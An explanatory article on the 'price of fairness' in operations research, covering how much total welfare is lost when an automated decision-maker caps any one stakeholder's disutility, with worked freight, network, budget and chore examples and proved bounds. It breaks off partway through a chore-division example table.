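# The welfare cost of capping the worst-off person's disutility in AI decisions, and whether it is bounded

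## What does it mean to cap the worst-off person's disutility, and how is the loss measured?

The price of fairness is the total welfare that a decision-maker gives up by following a fairness rule. The concept is used in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and in fair division, the study of how to split goods or burdens among people who value them differently. It applies when one decision affects many people unevenly and the option with the highest total welfare is bad for somebody. An AI system that routes freight or assigns patients to hospitals makes such decisions. One way to protect the worst-off people is to set a limit on the harm any one person may suffer, regardless of the effect on the total. This cap can reduce total welfare because it may rule out the option that is best overall.

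Two groups independently introduced the term "price of fairness". *The Price of Fairness* (2011), by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, started from air traffic. When bad weather strikes, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to rebuild the day's flight schedule. Researchers had already published methods that could dramatically cut the airlines' total delay costs, but most were not put into practice, ostensibly because some airlines would have ended up worse off than under the existing system. *The efficiency of fair division* (2012), by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, started from the theory of dividing a cake, or a list of chores, among several people. A related but older concept, the price of anarchy, measures what a system loses when its users act selfishly. In the basic theory of the price of fairness, the decision-maker knows everyone's utilities and has full control, so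 any loss comes from the fairness rule alone.

### Stakeholders, utility and disutility

A stakeholder is anyone whose welfare a decision changes, whether or not they use the system that makes it. Someone who has never ordered a parcel is still a stakeholder in the delivery software that sends lorries past their door. *Appendix A* to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework likewise includes among affected individuals people who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system".

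Each option gives each stakeholder a utility, a number for how well things turn out for that person. When a decision mainly distributes burdens, it is easier to use disutility, a non-negative number for how badly the decision affects a person. Adding these numbers across people only makes sense if a unit means roughly the same for everyone. To make units comparable, Caragiannis and colleagues scale the numbers so that each person's disutility for doing all the chores is exactly 1.

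The utilitarian optimum is the option with the greatest total utility or, if one counts harms, the least total disutility. The total does not depend on how it is distributed among people, so the optimum may harm a few people for the benefit of others.

Suppose a freight-routing system must choose between two plans for ten streets, each treated as one stakeholder. Plan A sends all the lorries down one street, which gives that street 10 units of disutility and the other nine none. Plan B spreads the lorries out, which gives every street 9 units. Total disutility is 10 under plan A and 90 under plan B, so plan A is the utilitarian optimum, but the residents of the busy street may well object to it.

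Planners who route hazardous goods face a similar choice. Cappanera and Nonato (2024) point out in *Incorporating Fairness Into the Gateway-Based Risk Mitigation Policy for Hazmat Transport* that when many shipments run between the same two places, sending them all on the safest route minimises total risk. That is clearly unfair to the people who live along it. One study they review looks for routes that minimise total risk while keeping the risk on every road link below a threshold. The threshold is in effect a disutility cap.

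### The cap

A disutility cap is a rule that no stakeholder's disutility may exceed a stated level $D$. Write $X$ for the set of available options, $n$ for the number of stakeholders and $d_i(x)$ for the disutility of person $i$ under option $x$. The decision-maker then solves

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i(x) \le D \ \text{ for every } i.$$

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives a general form for fairness constraints, in which a measure of efficiency is maximised subject to a lower bound on a measure of social welfare. Minimising total disutility while capping the worst-off person's disutility at $D$ is a special case, where the efficiency measure is minus the total disutility, the welfare measure is minus the largest individual disutility, and the lower bound is $-D$.

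What the cap does depends on where $D$ sits. In the ten-street case a cap of 10 or more changes nothing, since plan A already satisfies it. Anywhere from 9 up to just under 10 the cap is binding, meaning that the utilitarian optimum violates it, and only plan B is left. Below 9 neither plan will do and the problem has no solution. The dividing line is

$$D^{*} = \min_{x \in X} \; \max_{i} \; d_i(x),$$

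the smallest value that the largest disutility can take. No option satisfies a cap below $D^{*}$, and the decision-maker then has to loosen the cap or find a new option. Sending no freight at all might look like a way out. But if that is a real option it belongs in $X$ from the start, with its own disutilities for the people whose goods never arrive.

The system could also choose between the plans by lottery. The utility set is the set of all combinations of individual utilities that the available decisions can produce, and it is convex if any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Two indivisible plans give a utility set of two points, which is not convex. Bertsimas and colleagues note that choosing at random can make such a set convex if one counts expected utilities. Suppose the system picks plan A with probability $p$ and plan B otherwise. The busy street's expected disutility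 is $10p + 9(1-p) = 9 + p$, which breaks a cap of 9 for any $p$ above zero. The lottery therefore doesn't help at this cap, though it does at looser ones. It also helps only if the cap applies to expected disutility. If the cap applies to the actual outcome, any cap below 10 rules out a lottery that could select plan A.

Similar rules are already in use outside computing. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed, and the size of each person's dose as low as is reasonable given the economic and social circumstances. It then adds restrictions on the dose or risk to any individual from a particular source, to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes" of this optimisation. As with plan A, the worry is that a procedure that looks for the best overall balance may find it by concentrating the harm on a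 few people.

### Minimax and max-min fairness

The minimax solution is the option whose largest individual disutility is as small as possible. That disutility, $D^{*}$, is the tightest cap that any option can meet. In the ten-street case, the minimax solution is plan B. Bianco, Caramia and Giordani, in *A Bilevel Network Flow Model for Planning HazMat Shipments*, build this aim into a two-level model. The upper level sets road capacities to minimize the highest risk on any link, and the lower level routes the shipments at the least total risk those capacities allow. They ran the model on the main roads of the Lazio region in Italy, a network of 331 nodes and 879 links.

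Several options can tie for minimax, and the tie-breaking rule then matters. Suppose the freight system has two further plans. Plan C puts 9 units on one street, 8 on a second and none on the rest, for a total of 17. Plan E puts 9 units on the same street as plan C does and 7 on each of the others, for a total of 72. Plans B, C and E all have a largest disutility of 9, so all three are minimax solutions. Plan B is wasteful, because plan E is better for nine streets and worse for none.

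Radunović and Le Boudec (2006) note in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* that a rule based only on the worst-off person can leave room to help somebody at nobody's expense. The standard solution for benefits is max-min fairness, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. For burdens, min-max fairness lowers the largest disutility as far as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Under a min-max fair option, nobody's disutility can be reduced without increasing that of somebody who already suffers at least as much.

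Min-max fairness and a cap of 9 give different answers here. Min-max fairness compares the second-largest disutilities, which are 9, 8 and 7, and so leads to plan E, with a total of 72. The capped problem minimizes the total among the options that pass, which leads to plan C, with 17. In general, the loss from a cap at $D^{*}$ is never greater than the loss from min-max fairness, because the min-max fair option is among those that satisfy the cap. A proved limit on the loss from min-max fairness is therefore also a limit on the loss from the tightest cap.

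However, a cap ignores inequality below $D$. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field's methods, covers softer rules that take it into account. One kind maximizes the total until inequity becomes unacceptable, then gives priority to the worst-off and anyone close enough to them, with a parameter $\Delta$ setting how close that is. Because a cap compares each person with a fixed number rather than with other people, it is easier to state and check, but someone has to pick the number.

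Capping the worst-off person's disutility does not always raise total disutility. In one of Radunović and Le Boudec's examples, two servers must together send a client at least 7 units of data per second, and the second server's link can carry only 3. The min-max fair split has the first server send 4 and the second send 3. If each server's disutility is its load, the total is 7, which is the lowest possible because the client must receive at least 7 units.

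### Three measures of the price

Go back to plans A and B alone, with a cap of 9. One can state what the cap costs in three ways.

The cost ratio is total disutility under the rule divided by the least total disutility, here 90/10 = 9. A ratio of 1 means no loss. Caragiannis and colleagues use this ratio for chores. The additive loss is the difference between these totals, here 80 units. The relative loss is the reduction in total utility under the rule divided by the greatest total utility. Bertsimas and colleagues call this the price of fairness, and it lies between 0 and 1 if utilities are non-negative.

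The relative loss needs one more fact, namely how well off each street would be with no freight. Call that utility $v$, the same for every street. Total utility is $10v - 10$ under plan A and $10v - 90$ under plan B, so the relative loss is

$$\frac{80}{10v - 10} = \frac{8}{v - 1}.$$

Utilities stay non-negative only if $v$ is at least 10. The relative loss is 89% at $v = 10$, about 8% at $v = 100$ and 0.8% at $v = 1000$, although the lorries and the streets are the same in all three cases. Someone who wants to make the loss from the cap look small can choose a large $v$ as the baseline, so a relative loss quoted without its baseline is close to meaningless when the decision is about harms.

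The cost ratio does not depend on $v$, but it has a similar weakness because it depends on what counts as zero disutility. Suppose every street already bears 10 units from ordinary traffic and the planners decide to include them. The totals become 110 and 190, the equivalent cap becomes 19, and the ratio drops from 9 to about 1.7. The additive loss is still 80, but it is hard to compare across systems because it is measured in units of disutility. If the units were a tenth the size, the same loss would be 800.

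For benefits, the ratio and the relative loss can be converted into each other. If $r$ is the greatest total utility divided by the total under the rule, the relative loss is $1 - 1/r$, so a ratio of 9/8 is a loss of one ninth. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026) defines the price as a ratio, and *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines it as a relative loss. For harms, the conversion requires a baseline. In the example above, the same cost ratio of 9 corresponded to a relative loss of 89% in one case and 0.8% in another.

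### One case, the worst case, and what "bounded" means

The figures so far describe a single instance with ten streets, two plans and one cap. A theorem about the price of fairness usually gives an upper limit on the price across a class of instances, such as all ways of dividing chores among $n$ people. The limit is tight if some instance reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. An instance with a price of 9 shows only that the worst case in its class is at least 9.

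Whether the loss is bounded can depend on how it is measured. Suppose plan A still puts 10 units on one street, plan B puts 9 on each of $n$ streets, and the cap is still 9. The cost ratio is $9n/10$, which is 90 for a hundred streets and 900 for a thousand. Both this ratio and the additive loss, $9n - 10$, grow without bound as $n$ increases. With $v = 10$, the relative loss is $(9n - 10)/(10n - 10)$, which rises towards 90% but never reaches it.

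"Bounded" can also mean different things for a single measure, as results on chores by Caragiannis and colleagues show. One of their rules, proportionality, requires that each of $n$ people bear a disutility of at most $1/n$, on a scale where doing all the chores counts as 1. This is a disutility cap with $D = 1/n$. For two people and chores that can be split at will, the cost ratio never exceeds 9/8, a constant. For $n$ people and indivisible chores, the tight bound is $n$, so the ratio is limited for any given group, but the limit rises with the size of the group. Under another rule, envy-freeness, nobody may prefer someone else's share of the chores to their own. For three or more people and indivisible chores, the ratio under this rule has no limit, because the least total disutility can be arbitrarily close to zero while every envy-free allocation has a total disutility of at least $1/(2n)$.

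Relative loss can never exceed 1, so "not bounded" here means that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1, where all of the achievable total utility is lost. Bertsimas and colleagues give a two-person example in which either one person takes all the resources and gets a utility of 1, or the two split them and get a tiny $\varepsilon$ each. Max-min fairness requires the split, so the relative loss is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The bounds they prove do not cover this example because its utility set is not convex.

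Two conventions in these worst-case results affect how far they carry over to a cap. The first is which permitted option is compared with the optimum. The usual price uses the best one. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) also defines a strong price, which uses the worst. With plans C and E included again, a cap of 9 has a cost ratio of 1.7 by the usual definition and 9 by the strong one, because plan B also satisfies the cap. The usual price is the right one for a system that minimises the total subject to the cap, but the strong price is a safer guide for a system that may choose any option that satisfies the cap.

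The second convention is how to treat instances where no option satisfies the rule. Caragiannis and colleagues exclude them. Bei and colleagues object that such instances can be very simple (two people and one indivisible good are enough), so a "worst case" computed without them misses situations that arise in practice. Excluding them can also make a stricter rule appear to lose less welfare than a looser one. In the ten-street case, a cap of 9 has a cost ratio of 9, but no plan meets a cap of 8, so under that cap the instance is excluded and doesn't count toward the worst case. A cap at $D^{*}$ avoids this problem because at least one option always meets it, but finding $D^{*}$ requires knowing the options first. An authority that fixes a number in advance can't be sure that any option will meet it.

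## How much can be lost when benefits are shared out?

When the utility set is convex and everyone could do equally well at best, the worst-case loss depends only on the number of people. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that max-min fairness among $n$ people loses at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

of the greatest total utility. A person's maximum here is the utility they would get if the decision-maker cared about nobody else, and the theorem assumes that this is the same positive number for everyone. It also assumes that the utility set is compact, which means that utilities are limited in size and the set includes its own boundary, so a best option exists. It doesn't matter what the decision-maker is sharing out. The bound is tight for every $n$ from 2 upwards.

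The table gives the worst case for several group sizes, with each person's maximum set at 1.

| People | Greatest total utility | Total under max-min fairness | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 66.9% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 96.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | just under 2 | 99.9996% |

In these worst cases, the total under max-min fairness stays below 2, while the greatest possible total grows to about half the number of people. Bertsimas and colleagues stress the top of the table, where a decision-maker serving only a few people can be fair and lose a fairly small share of the greatest possible total. For a hundred people or more, the theorem alone allows almost all of the total to be lost.

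### Why the bound holds

We scale the utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1, and let $\varphi$ be the highest utility that everyone can have at the same time. Since the set of achievable utilities is convex, the decision-maker can draw lots for who gets their maximum, which gives each person an expected utility of at least $1/n$, so $\varphi$ is at least $1/n$. Max-min fairness gives everyone at least $\varphi$, so the total is at least $n\varphi$.

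The next step is to limit the utilitarian total. The point at which everyone has exactly $\varphi$ lies on the boundary of the utility set. At any boundary point of a convex set, one can lay a flat surface (in two dimensions, a line) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. This surface is called a supporting hyperplane. In algebra, there are weights $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

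$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j u_j \le \varphi \quad \text{for every achievable } (u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

A person's weight measures how much of the group's scope for utility each unit of their own utility uses up. The proof assumes that if an outcome is achievable, so is any outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. This is harmless because neither rule would choose the worse outcome, and it ensures that no weight is negative. It also means that one person can have a utility of 1 while everyone else has 0. Putting that outcome into the inequality gives $\gamma_j \le \varphi$ for every person $j$.

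Finding the greatest total is now like packing a knapsack. Each person is an item with weight $\gamma_j$, the knapsack holds a weight of $\varphi$, and the aim is to pack as many items as possible, fractions included. All the items together weigh 1, so a weight of at least $1 - \varphi$ stays outside. Since no item weighs more than $\varphi$, the part left outside amounts to at least $(1-\varphi)/\varphi = 1/\varphi - 1$ items. The greatest total is therefore at most

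$$n - \left(\frac{1}{\varphi} - 1\right) = n + 1 - \frac{1}{\varphi}.$$

Dividing the two results gives the share of the greatest total that max-min fairness is sure to keep:

$$\frac{\text{total under max-min fairness}}{\text{greatest total}} \ \ge\ \frac{n\varphi}{n + 1 - 1/\varphi}.$$

Only $\varphi$ is still unknown. Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero gives $\varphi = 2/(n+1)$, where the right-hand side reaches its minimum, $4n/(n+1)^2$. Subtracting this minimum from 1 gives the theorem.

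The right-hand side equals 1 at both ends of the range, and the loss is largest in between. If $\varphi = 1$, everyone can have their maximum at once. If $\varphi = 1/n$, the greatest total is at most 1, and an equal split achieves it.

Someone who knows $\varphi$ for their own problem can get a tighter bound by stopping before the last step. With 100 people and $\varphi = 0.5$, the loss is at most 49.5%, about half the worst-case figure of 96.1%.

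### Cases that reach the bound

The smallest tight case has two people and one unit of a resource. The first person needs half a unit to reach a utility of 1, and the second needs the whole unit. Splitting the unit equally gives the greatest total utility, 1.5, with 1 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Max-min fairness gives the first person a third of the unit and the second two thirds, so each has a utility of 2/3. The total falls to 4/3, a loss of one ninth, or 11.1%. Bertsimas and colleagues give a similar utility set for every even number of people.

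The example for odd numbers is a communication network with three links in a line, each of which can carry one unit of data per second. Five clients want to send data, and each client's utility is their transmission rate. Three clients have short routes, each over a different link, and the other two have long routes over all three links.

Any one client could have a rate of 1 if the others had none, so the maxima are equal. To get the greatest total, the network gives each short route a rate of 1 and shuts out the long ones, for a total of 3. Under max-min fairness, each link has to serve one short route and two long ones equally, so all five clients get 1/3 and the total is 5/3. The loss is

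$$1 - \frac{5/3}{3} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 44.4\%,$$

which is the bound for five people. Fairness is expensive here because a unit of rate on a long route takes a unit from each of three short ones. With $k$ links, $k$ short routes and $k-1$ long ones, the totals are $k$ and $(2k-1)/k$, and the loss again equals the bound. Nothing about the network is contrived, since long routes compete with short ones in any real network.

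### From max-min fairness to a cap

This theorem applies to a disutility cap if disutility means a person's shortfall from their own maximum. When every maximum is 1, person $i$ has a disutility of $1 - u_i$, so the cap $1 - u_i \le D$ is equivalent to the floor $u_i \ge 1 - D$. The tightest cap that any option can meet is $D^{*} = 1 - \varphi$.

The max-min fair option gives everyone at least $\varphi$, so it meets every cap that any option can meet. As with min-max fairness for burdens, such a cap therefore loses no more than the fairness rule does, so the bound of $(n-1)^2/(n+1)^2$ also applies to the cap.

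The bound is tight for caps too. In the five-client network, the utilitarian optimum leaves each long route with a shortfall of 1. Capping the shortfall at 2/3 means every client must get a rate of at least 1/3. Three clients share each link, so these minimum rates use all the capacity, and the only option left is the one with a total of 5/3. The cap alone therefore reduces the total by the full 44.4%.

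This guarantee is about relative loss. Counted as disutility, the same change raises the total from 2 to 10/3, a cost ratio of 5/3.

### What convexity does

The proof uses convexity twice, first to show that $\varphi$ is at least $1/n$ and then to lay the flat surface against the set. Without convexity, the loss can approach 100% even for two people. In the earlier example, either one person takes everything and has a utility of 1, or both get a tiny $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, max-min fairness loses 98% of the total, far above the theorem's limit of 11.1%. The first step of the proof fails here because $\varphi$ is 0.01, below the required 0.5.

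Suppose the decision-maker may toss a coin to decide who takes everything. Each person then has an expected utility of 0.5, the total is 1 and the loss is zero. Bertsimas and colleagues mention a practical case that can be similar, which is controlling transmission power in a mobile network with severe interference. Two phones transmitting at full power at the same time may drown each other out. Letting them take turns would have the same effect as the coin toss.

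Many problems are convex without any lottery. A problem is convex if the resources are divisible, some can go unused, and each person's utility depends only on their own share and never rises faster as the share grows. An allocation halfway between two others then gives each person at least the average of their utilities in those two.

The loss can be large when the set isn't convex, but it doesn't have to be. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, studied indivisible goods whose utility to each person is an independent random draw from one distribution. With $n$ goods and $n$ people, where $n$ is large, the worst-off person's utility under max-min fairness is close to the value that a single draw exceeds with probability $(\ln n)/n$. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, that value is $1 - (\ln n)/n$, or about 0.95 for 100 people. No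 good is worth more than 1 to anyone, so in a typical case the loss is about 5% at most. Glazner and Leshem prove that the relative loss tends to zero as the group grows, provided that very high utilities are rare enough. This result depends heavily on the draws being independent, which rules out people who are hard to satisfy across the board, like the clients with long routes in the network.

### When some people can gain more than others

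Some people can gain far more from a decision than others. For this case, Bertsimas and colleagues apply max-min fairness to shares: each person's utility counts as a fraction of their own maximum, and the rule raises the lowest fraction as far as possible. If $u_j^{*}$ is person $j$'s maximum, the loss is at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \cdot \frac{\text{average of the } u_j^{*}}{\text{largest of the } u_j^{*}}.$$

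The last factor is 1 when the maxima are equal and shrinks as they become more unequal, which weakens the bound. In the five-client network, suppose a unit of rate is worth 2 to the clients with short routes and 1 to the others. The greatest total is then 6, and the total under max-min fairness is 8/3. The loss is 55.6%, which equals the bound.

For other patterns of maxima the formula is too pessimistic. Take two people with maxima of $M$ and 1, where $M$ is at least 1. Going through the steps of the proof again with these maxima gives the exact worst case:

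$$\left(\frac{M}{M+2}\right)^2 \ \text{ for } M \le 2, \qquad \frac{M-1}{2M} \ \text{ for } M \ge 2.$$

At $M = 2$, the worst possible loss is 25%, while the general formula gives 33.3%. As $M$ grows, the worst possible loss rises towards 50% and the formula's value towards 55.6%.

The loss is also never more than $1 - 1/n$, whatever the maxima are. Drawing lots gives everyone at least $1/n$ of their own maximum, so the max-min fair total is at least $1/n$ of the sum of the maxima, and the greatest total can't exceed that sum.

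No lower limit works for every pattern. Suppose the decision-maker can serve only one person at a time, and one person's maximum is $M$ while everyone else's is 1. The greatest total is $M$, max-min fairness gives a total of $(M + n - 1)/n$, and the loss approaches $1 - 1/n$ as $M$ grows. For ten people, the supremum of the loss is therefore 90%, while the general formula guarantees only that the loss stays below 96.7%.

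All these results depend on measuring each person's utility as a share of the most that person could get. Suppose one person can reach a utility of at most 0.01. The decision-maker can give two people 0.01 each, give the first person nothing and the second 1, or choose between these options by lottery. The lotteries make the set of possible outcomes convex, but a rule that maximizes the lowest utility, rather than the lowest share, still picks the first option and loses 98% of the total to raise the first person's utility by 0.01.

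A cap in absolute units can have the same effect. In the choice between freight plans A and B, each street has a baseline utility of 10. Plan A leaves the busy street with 0 and the other nine with 10 each, while plan B leaves every street with 1. The busy street's maximum is therefore 1, and every other street's is 10. The cap of 9 on disutility rules out plan A and loses 89% of total utility, although the formula for unequal maxima allows a loss of at most 69.9% for these ten streets. The loss can exceed that bound because the cap guarantees the busy street all of its maximum, whatever share the others get. If lotteries are allowed, max-min fairness on shares would choose plan A with a probability of about 0.47 and lose 46.8%. So when maxima differ, these bounds limit the loss from capping each person's percentage shortfall, but not the loss from capping disutility at a fixed number of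 units.

### Proportional fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues also bound the loss from proportional fairness, a milder rule that belongs, like max-min fairness, to a family called α-fairness. It picks the option from which switching to any other achievable option would change people's utilities by percentages that sum to zero or less. When the set of achievable utilities is convex, this option has the greatest product of utilities. If everyone's maximum utility is equal, the loss is at most $1 - (2\sqrt{n} - 1)/n$, which is 8.6% for two people, 30.6% for five and 81% for a hundred. The bound is tight whenever $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number. In a three-link network with six long routes instead of two, max-min fairness gives all nine clients 1/7 and loses 57.1%. Proportional fairness loses only 44.4%, because it raises the short routes to 1/3 and cuts the long ones to 1/9. It guarantees each person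 only $1/n$ of their maximum, so its lower bound carries over only to caps that allow a shortfall of $1 - 1/n$ or more.

### When everyone shares the same outcome

The worst cases so far involve people who compete for a resource. Many decisions instead produce one outcome for everybody, such as a city's budget. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) analyses a budget that a group divides among $m$ projects. Each person approves of at least one project, and their utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to projects they approve of. The utilitarian optimum spends everything on the most popular project. If six people out of ten approve only of project a and the other four only of project b, a gets the whole budget.

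This problem satisfies the assumptions of the theorem. The budget is divisible, and each person's utility reaches its maximum of 1 when the whole budget goes to projects they approve of. But Michorzewski and colleagues found a bound that depends on the number of projects, not the number of people. With $m$ projects, max-min fairness always keeps at least $1/m$ of the greatest possible total utility.

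An equal split among the projects gives everyone at least $1/m$, so max-min fairness does too, and its total is at least $n/m$. The greatest possible total is at most $n$, which is at most $m$ times the max-min total.

An example with four projects and 1,000 people comes close to the bound. The first project has 997 supporters, each of the others has one, and nobody approves of more than one project. Spending everything on the first project gives a total of 997. Max-min fairness gives each project a quarter of the budget, for a total of 250, which is a loss of 74.9%. With more supporters of the first project, the loss would rise towards 75% but never exceed it. The bound based on the number of people allows a loss of 99.6% for 1,000 people. The bound based on the number of projects is stronger whenever there are fewer projects than about a quarter of the number of people.

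The same proof works outside budgeting if everyone has the same maximum utility, the list of $m$ options includes a best option for each person, and the options can be mixed. Any achievable cap on shortfall then reduces total utility by at most a fraction $1 - 1/m$, however many people the decision affects.

With many projects, even a very low floor can greatly reduce total utility. Michorzewski and colleagues study individual fair share, a rule that guarantees each of $n$ people a utility of at least $1/n$. Suppose there are 110 people and 101 projects. Ten people approve only of one popular project, and the other hundred each approve only of a project of their own. Meeting the floor requires giving 1/110 of the budget to each of the hundred small projects, which leaves 10/110 for the popular one. Total utility is then about 1.8, compared with 10 if the popular project gets everything.

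A guarantee of less than 1% of each person's maximum reduces the total by 82%, even though, stated as a cap, it allows a shortfall of more than 99%. Raising the floor to 1/101, the highest level possible, increases the loss only to 89%. The loss is large because so many people each need separate spending.

Any rule that satisfies individual fair share can guarantee at most $2/\sqrt{m}$ of the greatest total utility. Proportional fairness satisfies it and always keeps at least $2/\sqrt{m} - 2/m$, which is close to that limit. It also guarantees that people who all approve of the same project get an average utility at least equal to their share of the population. Adding this protection for groups therefore makes almost no difference to the worst case.

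Michorzewski and colleagues also simulated votes by 1,000 people on 10 or 50 projects, using three ways of generating preferences and 500 random instances of each. Max-min fairness kept between 72% and 97% of the greatest possible total welfare on average, and never less than 49%. The guaranteed minimums are much lower, at 10% for 10 projects and 2% for 50. However, the simulated voters approved of about half the projects on average, which makes it easy to find spending that pleases nearly everyone. In the worst cases, each person approves of a single project, and Michorzewski and colleagues note that this is when fairness and total welfare conflict most. The averages are therefore weak evidence about populations in which most people care about one thing each.

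## How much can be lost when harms are shared out?

When a decision distributes harms, obeying a cap can multiply total disutility by almost the number of stakeholders, but never by more than that number. The proof is much shorter than the one for max-min fairness, and it works whether or not the set of outcomes is convex.

Write $T^{*}$ for the least total disutility and $T_D$ for the least total among the options that meet a cap of $D$. If the cap binds, somebody bears more than $D$ at the utilitarian optimum. Nobody else bears less than zero, so $T^{*} > D$. Under an option that meets the cap, each of the $n$ stakeholders bears at most $D$, so $T_D \le nD$. Therefore

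$$\frac{T_D}{T^{*}} < n \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_D - T^{*} < (n-1)D.$$

The second inequality means that average disutility per person rises by less than $D$, however many people there are. Both limits also apply to the strong price, because $nD$ is an upper bound for every option that meets the cap, including the worst one.

The bound on the ratio is tighter if the utilitarian optimum puts several people over the cap. With $k$ people over it, $T^{*}$ is more than $kD$, so the ratio is less than $n/k$. For example, if the optimum puts 50 out of 1,000 households over the cap, obeying the cap multiplies total disutility by less than 20.

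The ten-street example nearly reaches both limits. With a cap of 9, plan B raises the total from 10 to 90, so the cost ratio is 9 against a limit of 10, and the additive loss is 80 against a limit of 81. If plan A put 9.01 units on the busy street instead of 10, the ratio would be 9.99 and the additive loss 80.99. The same construction works for any number of streets, so neither limit can be lowered. These worst cases are odd, though, because in the ten-street example the total rises almost tenfold to spare one street a hundredth of a unit.

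Mixing the plans by lottery doesn't lower the loss, because plan B is still the only choice at this cap. Lotteries helped with benefits because they give each person a fair chance of their maximum. Here the same street does worst under both plans, and no mixture can bring its burden below 9.

The proof needs three assumptions. Disutilities must be non-negative, or other stakeholders' gains could cancel out the burden on a person whose disutility exceeds the cap. They must be on a common scale, with the same cap for everyone. At least one option must keep everyone within the cap, since otherwise $T_D$ does not exist.

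### A bound from the operator's own data

A limit of $n$ says little about a system that affects a million people. An operator who has already found the utilitarian optimum can do better by keeping the actual value of $T^{*}$ in the calculation. If $\bar d = T^{*}/n$ is the average disutility at the optimum, then

$$\frac{T_D}{T^{*}} \le \frac{D}{\bar d} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_D - T^{*} \le n\,(D - \bar d).$$

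In the ten-street example, the average is 1 and the cap is 9, so the formulas give 9 and 80. Both are exact because plan B puts every street at the cap.

Suppose a delivery system affects 2,000 households, and the plan with the lowest total disutility causes 3 units per household on average but 40 for the worst-hit household. Capping each household's disutility at 12 can then multiply the total by at most 4, while the general bound allows a factor of almost 2,000. The operator can calculate this figure without solving the capped problem, but needs to know that some plan meets the cap.

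The formula's limit rises with $D$, although loosening a cap can never increase the loss. The operator should therefore enter the lowest cap it knows it can meet. If some plan keeps every household at 8 or below, the cap of 12 multiplies total disutility by at most 8/3. That plan's total disutility gives a limit at least as tight, because the best plan under the cap can't have a higher total.

The bound is most useful when the optimum already spreads harm widely, because average harm is then not far below the cap. If the optimum concentrates harm on a few people, the average is tiny and the bound is weak.

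### Chores and a cap of 1/n

The best-studied cap on harms is proportionality in the division of chores, where $D = 1/n$ if doing all the chores counts as a disutility of 1. By the general argument, total disutility is at most 1 under the cap and more than $1/n$ at an optimum that violates it, so the ratio is below $n$. Caragiannis and colleagues prove their upper bound the same way.

For two people and divisible chores, the worst-case loss is much smaller. Suppose the first person has a disutility of 1 for washing up and none for sweeping, while the second has 2/3 for washing up and 1/3 for sweeping. The division with the lowest total disutility gives the second person all the washing up and the first all the sweeping, for a total of 2/3. If each person's disutility is capped at 1/2, the second person can do only three quarters of the washing up. The first does the remaining quarter, adding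 1/4, and the total rises to 3/4. The ratio of the two totals is 9/8, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no two-person case with divisible chores has a higher ratio.

Their example for $n$ people has the same structure and gives a ratio of $(n+1)^2/4n$, which is about 3 for ten people and 25.5 for a hundred. This ratio is the reciprocal of the share of total utility that max-min fairness is guaranteed to keep. It grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group and is about a quarter of the general limit.

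It falls short of $n$ here because the person who minds a chore least can keep doing part of it. Suppose that at the optimum one person bears the whole total, $T$, and everyone else bears nothing. Under the cap, this person keeps a fraction $1/(nT)$ of their work, at a cost of $1/n$. The others can share the rest equally without breaking the cap, and this adds at most $1 - 1/(nT)$, since nobody's disutility for all the chores is more than 1. The cost ratio is therefore at most

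$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + 1 - \frac{1}{nT}\right),$$

which is largest at $T = 2/(n+1)$, where it equals $(n+1)^2/4n$. For optima that spread the burden over several people, Caragiannis and colleagues prove only the limit of $n$.

When the chores are indivisible, the worst case is exactly $n$. Their example for ten people has nineteen chores:

- Nine chores cost 0.0001 to each of the first nine people and 0.0999 to the tenth.
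- Nine chores cost 0.0998 to each of the first nine people and 0.0001 to the tenth.
- One chore costs 0.1009 to each of the first nine people and 0.1 to the tenth.

At the optimum, the tenth person does the last two kinds of chore and bears a disutility of 0.1009, which exceeds the cap of 0.1 by less than 1%. The group's total is 0.1018. Under the cap, only the tenth person can do the last chore, and it brings them to the limit. Each of the others then has to do one chore with a disutility of 0.0998, and the total rises to 0.9991, almost ten times the optimum. As the smallest disutilities shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches 10.

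### Why envy-freeness can cost more than any cap

A cap of $D$ doesn't change the optimum if total disutility at the optimum is at most $D$, because then no one person can bear more than $D$. Envy-freeness and equitability (the rule that everyone must bear the same disutility) have no such threshold, because they compare people with each other and a difference of any size can violate them.

Caragiannis and colleagues show this for envy-freeness with an example that, for three people, has six indivisible chores:

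| | Chores 1 and 2, each | Chore 3 | Chores 4 and 5, each | Chore 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.001 | 1/3 | 1/3 − 0.001 |
| Cat | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

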